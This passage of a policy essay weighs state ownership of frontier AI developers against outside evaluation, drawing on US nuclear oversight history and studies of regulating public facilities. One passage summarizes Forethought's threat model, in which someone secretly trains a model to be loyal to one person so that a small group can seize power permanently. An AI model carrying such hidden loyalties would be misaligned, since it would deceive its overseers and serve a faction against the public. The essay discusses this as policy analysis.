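The next premise is that outsiders never see enough. METR's report on Anthropic was redacted and OpenAI keeps lists of approved staff, which both support this premise. A government that owned a developer could demand any document, but the public might end up with less access than it has now. A company can redact a report, but a state can also classify it and prosecute anyone who reveals its contents. Governments can also get deep access without ownership, since European law already lets officials demand everything a developer's employees can see.

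Ackerman and others also argue that the stakes resemble those of nuclear weapons. *Why Are We at the Mercy of the World's Weirdest Men?* (DT Next, 2026) asks readers to imagine the start of the Cold War with the chief executives of Lockheed and Boeing controlling the nuclear arsenal. Ackerman cites a draft bill, supported by Anthropic, that would let regulators block a model that might kill or seriously injure more than 50 people. He unfairly reads this as permission to harm up to 50, though a threshold for emergency orders doesn't make smaller harms legal. But his broader point is reasonable, since Anthropic's own proposal assumes that a commercial product could cause a disaster.

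The weapons comparison, though, supports only partial state ownership. Unlike bombs, AI models have everyday civilian uses. Even in the nuclear industry, the United States kept the bombs but has let private companies own reactors under licence since 1954. The state could similarly own military models and license the rest. This division would be harder to maintain in AI, because the same model may write software for a bank and find weaknesses in an enemy's network.

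Supporters conclude from these premises that only state control is enough. They argue that fines come too late and evaluators can only advise, whereas an owner can dismiss the managers and stop the work the same day. But an owner will do this only if it wants the work to stop, so the conclusion depends on who controls the state and what they want from the model.

### What a single project would do to power

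Forethought thinks a single Western project would concentrate power in three ways:

1. Competitors would disappear. The project would have more resources than any one company has today, and fewer people outside it would have both the expertise and the motive to expose wrongdoing.
2. Everyone else would have less access to advanced AI. Companies sell their best models because a rival would otherwise take their customers, and a single project could keep its best models to itself.
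3. The project and the government would grow closer. The president has limited time, so one project would get more attention than several would.

In the worst case, a small group could use the project to seize power permanently. Forethought describes one route, in which someone secretly trains a model to be loyal to a particular person. An independent expert would be more likely to notice this if there were several developers.

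A well-designed project could reduce these dangers, for instance by letting many companies adapt its models and sell access to them. The law could also bar the project from lobbying. Forethought doubts that such rules would last, because a government can repeal a rule more easily than a company can ignore its competitors. It concludes that centralization is "probably net bad", but stresses how uncertain this is. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, who opposes even small public stakes, says government control would also endanger freedom of speech.

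There are also good arguments for a single project. With several projects, a thief needs to break into only the least secure one. Forethought accepts that a single project would probably be harder to steal from, but expects spies to put in more effort. Each additional developer also makes its own decisions about which risks to take, and one reckless decision might be enough to cause a catastrophe. *AI centralization and the one ring*, a deliberately one-sided essay against a single project, grants that decentralized development may make high safety standards harder to maintain.

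If AI progress becomes very fast, a private company could also gain the power that Forethought fears. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* describes a scenario in which the first project to build AGI determines what happens next in the world. Many people would then prefer that an elected government hold that power rather than a chief executive, but they would be relying on the government to give it back.

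The objection is much weaker against a public developer that competes with private ones. It is also weaker if a government buys several companies and runs them separately, although they would all answer to the same president. For evaluation, the loss of expertise may matter most. Most people who understand frontier models well enough to test them gained that knowledge at a developer, and under a single project nearly all of them would have the same employer.

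### Alex Karp and the lawsuits

Alex Karp runs Palantir, which sells data software to armies and businesses. He has warned for months that the public may demand nationalization, partly because AI companies talk about eliminating jobs. In June he said that "the momentum is on the side of people who want to nationalize" the leading developers, according to Fortune. In September he argued instead that the companies need nationalization to protect themselves from lawsuits.

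According to NDTV's *Nationalise Us, Please*, Karp told CNBC that a company that builds something able to destroy a tenth of the world is liable for the damage and, if it discloses the danger, must also explain what it will do about it. He expects his own clients to sue. He doubts that a company with unlimited liability could sell shares to the public, so he thinks its only option is to ask the government to take it over. According to Il Foglio, he also thinks the companies want financial security because competition from models that anyone can download is straining their finances.

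Neither Altman nor Dario Amodei has asked for nationalization, so Karp is guessing at their motives. One of his predictions has already failed. Goble reports in *Socialism Promises Equality. Fascism Demands Obedience. Both Oppose Liberty* that Anthropic sold 980 million shares on 18 November at $83 each, above the expected range. That comes to about $81 billion. Investors evidently consider the risk acceptable, perhaps because shareholders in a bankrupt company lose only what they paid for their shares.

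Congress could also limit the companies' liability without owning them, as it did for nuclear power in 1957 when it capped what reactor operators would have to pay after an accident. And a takeover would not automatically end the lawsuits. If the government bought a company's shares, the company would still owe damages for what it had already done. Liability for later harm would depend largely on the law that set up the new owner. In 2019 the Supreme Court ruled that people can generally sue the TVA over its commercial activities much as they would sue a private company.

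If Congress granted immunity, outsiders would lose one of the few ways to force a developer to produce evidence. California's attorney general can demand documents from OpenAI in his lawsuit over the Hugging Face attack. A victim with no right to sue a national AI laboratory would have to rely on the government to investigate itself.

### How Washington could take over a company

Congress could pass a law to buy the developers. The Fifth Amendment requires "just compensation" when the government takes private property for public use, so Ackerman's plan to pay nothing would face a strong constitutional challenge. He later acknowledged that France paid huge sums for the industries it nationalized in the 1980s. At the $1.4 trillion valuation that OpenAI was seeking in the autumn, that company alone would cost roughly a fifth of what the federal government spends in a year. Waiting for the markets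 to reject the companies would make them cheaper, but the timing of a safety measure would then depend on a crash.

Ackerman would instead use the Defense Production Act of 1950. *How To Expropriate An Artificial Intelligence Oligarchy*, in his newsletter Forever Wars, explains that it lets the president put the government's orders ahead of a company's other customers in the name of national security. It has two important limits:

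- In 1952 President Truman seized the country's steel mills during a labour dispute, and the Supreme Court ruled in the *Youngstown* case that he had no power to do so.
- In 1953 Congress let the part of the act that allowed the president to requisition property expire.

Ackerman concedes that the act may not permit outright nationalization. He suggests that the government could set contract prices so low that they almost amount to confiscation, or run insolvent companies through a receiver. He also hopes that Congress will restore the lapsed power, and that the threat of adding judges to the Supreme Court might persuade it to abandon *Youngstown*. Giving up that ruling to gain control of AI would sacrifice an important protection, because a president could then seize a newspaper's printing plant or a critic's company on similar grounds.

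S. Yash Kalash of the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank, thinks most democracies are unlikely to seize AI developers. In *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?* (2026), he argues that nationalization usually begins with smaller steps such as subsidies, government contracts and export controls. He wants strong barriers between a state's roles as shareholder, customer and regulator, so that officials can't use one role to influence decisions in another.

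The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic in early 2026, over a contract for military use of the company's models, shows how a state can use its position as a customer as leverage. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth warned that he could invoke the Defense Production Act. *Pentagon Threatens Defense Production Act on AI Companies*, published by the AI tools website AI Productivity, reports that the Pentagon also formally designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk" and offered OpenAI a similar contract. The warning and the designation contradict each other, since the first implies that the military needs Anthropic and the second that it shouldn't rely on the company.

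In its dispute with Anthropic, the Pentagon used its leverage to win cooperation on military uses, and nothing suggests it was trying to make the models safer. An administration that owned Anthropic could simply have replaced the managers who objected. This was a single dispute, so it can't show how every government would behave.

### The weapons plants that inspected themselves

The United States has tried combining ownership with oversight. Congress created the Atomic Energy Commission in 1946 to take charge of nuclear technology, including the weapons plants. From 1954 the commission also had to promote private nuclear power and regulate its safety. By the 1960s critics were complaining that its rules on radiation, reactor safety and plant location were too weak, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which later took over as regulator.

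The commission first tried to solve the problem internally. In 1961 it put promotion and regulation under different officials, and two years later moved them to separate sites. This did not satisfy the critics, and in 1973 the commission itself asked for a legal separation. Wellock and Boyle (2025), historians at the two successor agencies, recount how President Ford signed the law in October 1974 that abolished the commission. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took over regulating civilian reactors. Another agency received research and the weapons plants, and became part of the Department of Energy in 1977.

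The department continued to judge the safety of its own weapons plants, which private contractors ran for it. Congress created the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (DNFSB) in September 1988, after the Chernobyl disaster had alarmed the public and the government had begun to reveal how much damage the plants had done. According to the board, the department and its predecessors had operated the weapons complex for nearly half a century "without independent external oversight". In 1989 FBI agents raided the Rocky Flats plant near Denver, which made plutonium parts for bombs. Its contractor pleaded guilty to environmental crimes in 1992 and paid $18.5 million.

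The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, the outside evaluator, was created about 45 years after the government built its first nuclear weapons plants during the Second World War. Congress also made it weak. The board's official history describes a compromise under which it would advise the energy secretary rather than regulate the department. The board has five seats for experts in nuclear safety. The secretary must respond to its formal recommendations but can reject them.

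Even this limited arrangement has begun to fail. In the summer of 2026 the board's chair told Congress that the department had denied the board unredacted reports from top officials, schedules of highly hazardous activities and operational databases (Neugeboren, 2026, *Here's why a top safety watchdog can't get full access*). *DOE Again Denies Access to Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board* (nuclear-news, 2026), a campaign appeal, says only one of the five seats is filled because administrations of both parties left the others empty. Without a quorum, the board can't issue formal recommendations. The appeal also says the department has restricted the board's inspectors at Los Alamos, where the department is increasing production of plutonium bomb cores.

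These complaints closely resemble those of OpenAI's outside evaluators, even though the owner is the state and has no profit to protect. The department still has production targets to meet and secrets to keep, as would a national AI project.

Public ownership can work better with a stronger regulator. The federally owned Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA) also runs nuclear reactors, but it needs licences from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). In 1985 the TVA shut down all five of its working reactors because of safety problems. It could not restart any of them without the NRC's approval, and the first did not return to service until 1988. The weapons plants, which the state also owned, had no regulator that could keep them shut.

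### Do regulators go easy on public owners?

*When Governments Regulate Governments* (Konisky and Teodoro, 2016) tests whether regulators treat public and private owners alike. It compares publicly and privately owned American power plants, hospitals and water utilities, which are subject to the same environmental laws. The data cover more than 3,000 power plants and 1,000 hospitals from 2000 to 2011, and more than 4,200 water utilities from 2010 to 2013 (Indiana University, *Government agencies less likely than private to comply with environmental regulations*, 2015).

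| Facilities and law | What the researchers measured | Public facilities compared with similar private ones |
|---|---|---|
| Power plants and hospitals, Clean Air Act | Breaking the rules | 9% more likely |
| | High-priority violations | 20% more likely |
| | Punitive sanction after a violation | 1% less likely |
| | Fine after a violation | 20% less likely |
| Water utilities, Safe Drinking Water Act | Health violations | 14% more |
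| | Monitoring violations | 29% more likely |
| | Formal enforcement after a violation | 3% less likely |

The largest gap is in monitoring violations, which include failing to test the water as the law requires. This is the most worrying result for evaluation, because outsiders can't judge a utility that hasn't taken the measurements. The gaps in punishment are small, except for fines.

*Environmental Regulation* (Teodoro and Konisky, 2015) explains why ordinary penalties may have less effect on public owners. A company can often pass the cost of compliance on to its customers, but a public manager has to win political support for higher charges or taxes. A fine on a public agency also punishes the public that the regulator serves. And a regulator can't credibly threaten to close an essential service. In Teodoro and Konisky's example, the Environmental Protection Agency could hardly put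 the US Navy out of business.

The University of Kansas' *How Does the Deterrence Effect of Regulatory Enforcement Differ* describes a later study with more mixed results. Dietrich Earnhart and Sarah Jacobson examined water pollution from 728 private and 1,787 government-owned facilities in six states between 1997 and 2016. City sewage plants broke pollution limits more often than private facilities did, but they were better at reporting, and regulators took action against them more often. Other government facilities, such as public hospitals and power plants, broke the limits less often than private ones. After regulators punished a government facility, its violations fell, but the researchers found no significant effect on private facilities.

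Public owners are therefore not always worse, and regulators can influence them. Konisky warned against treating his results as a simple case for privatization, which can bring other problems, such as a loss of accountability. Both studies compare existing facilities, so unmeasured differences between public and private ones may explain part of the gaps.

A national AI laboratory would probably be harder to regulate than a city's sewage plant. It would have the president and the military as allies, and no other laboratory could take over its work if a regulator closed it. Fines would have little effect, because the laboratory would be paying the Treasury with the Treasury's own money. Emergency orders like those in the FRONTIER Act would also be weaker, because the Secretary of Commerce would be ordering the laboratory to stop a project that the president wanted to continue.

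### The six answers

| Question | Takeover or single national project | Public developer beside private ones | International body | American weapons plants since 1988 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the evaluator? | Not specified; the government by default | Not specified | Not specified; probably the member states | Congress created the safety board; the president nominates its members |
| Who pays? | Taxpayers | Taxpayers | Member states | Taxpayers |
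| What may it see? | Whatever the government allows | Potentially everything, if the developer publishes as much as Apertus does | Whatever the treaty allows | What it needs, in law; the Energy Department has refused some of it |
| Who decides what is published? | The government, which can classify findings | The developer or its ministry | The member states | The board for its own reports, except for secrets |
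| Who can stop a model or a plant? | The government | The government, for its own model only | The body's council | The energy secretary or the president |
| Who holds the evaluator to account? | Not specified | Not specified; probably the legislature | The member states | Congress and the president |

State ownership clearly settles only who pays and who can stop a model. A law creating a national project could settle most of the other questions by naming an outside evaluator from the start and letting it report directly to Congress. The evaluator should also be able to keep issuing findings when a president leaves its seats empty, which the nuclear safety board can't do.
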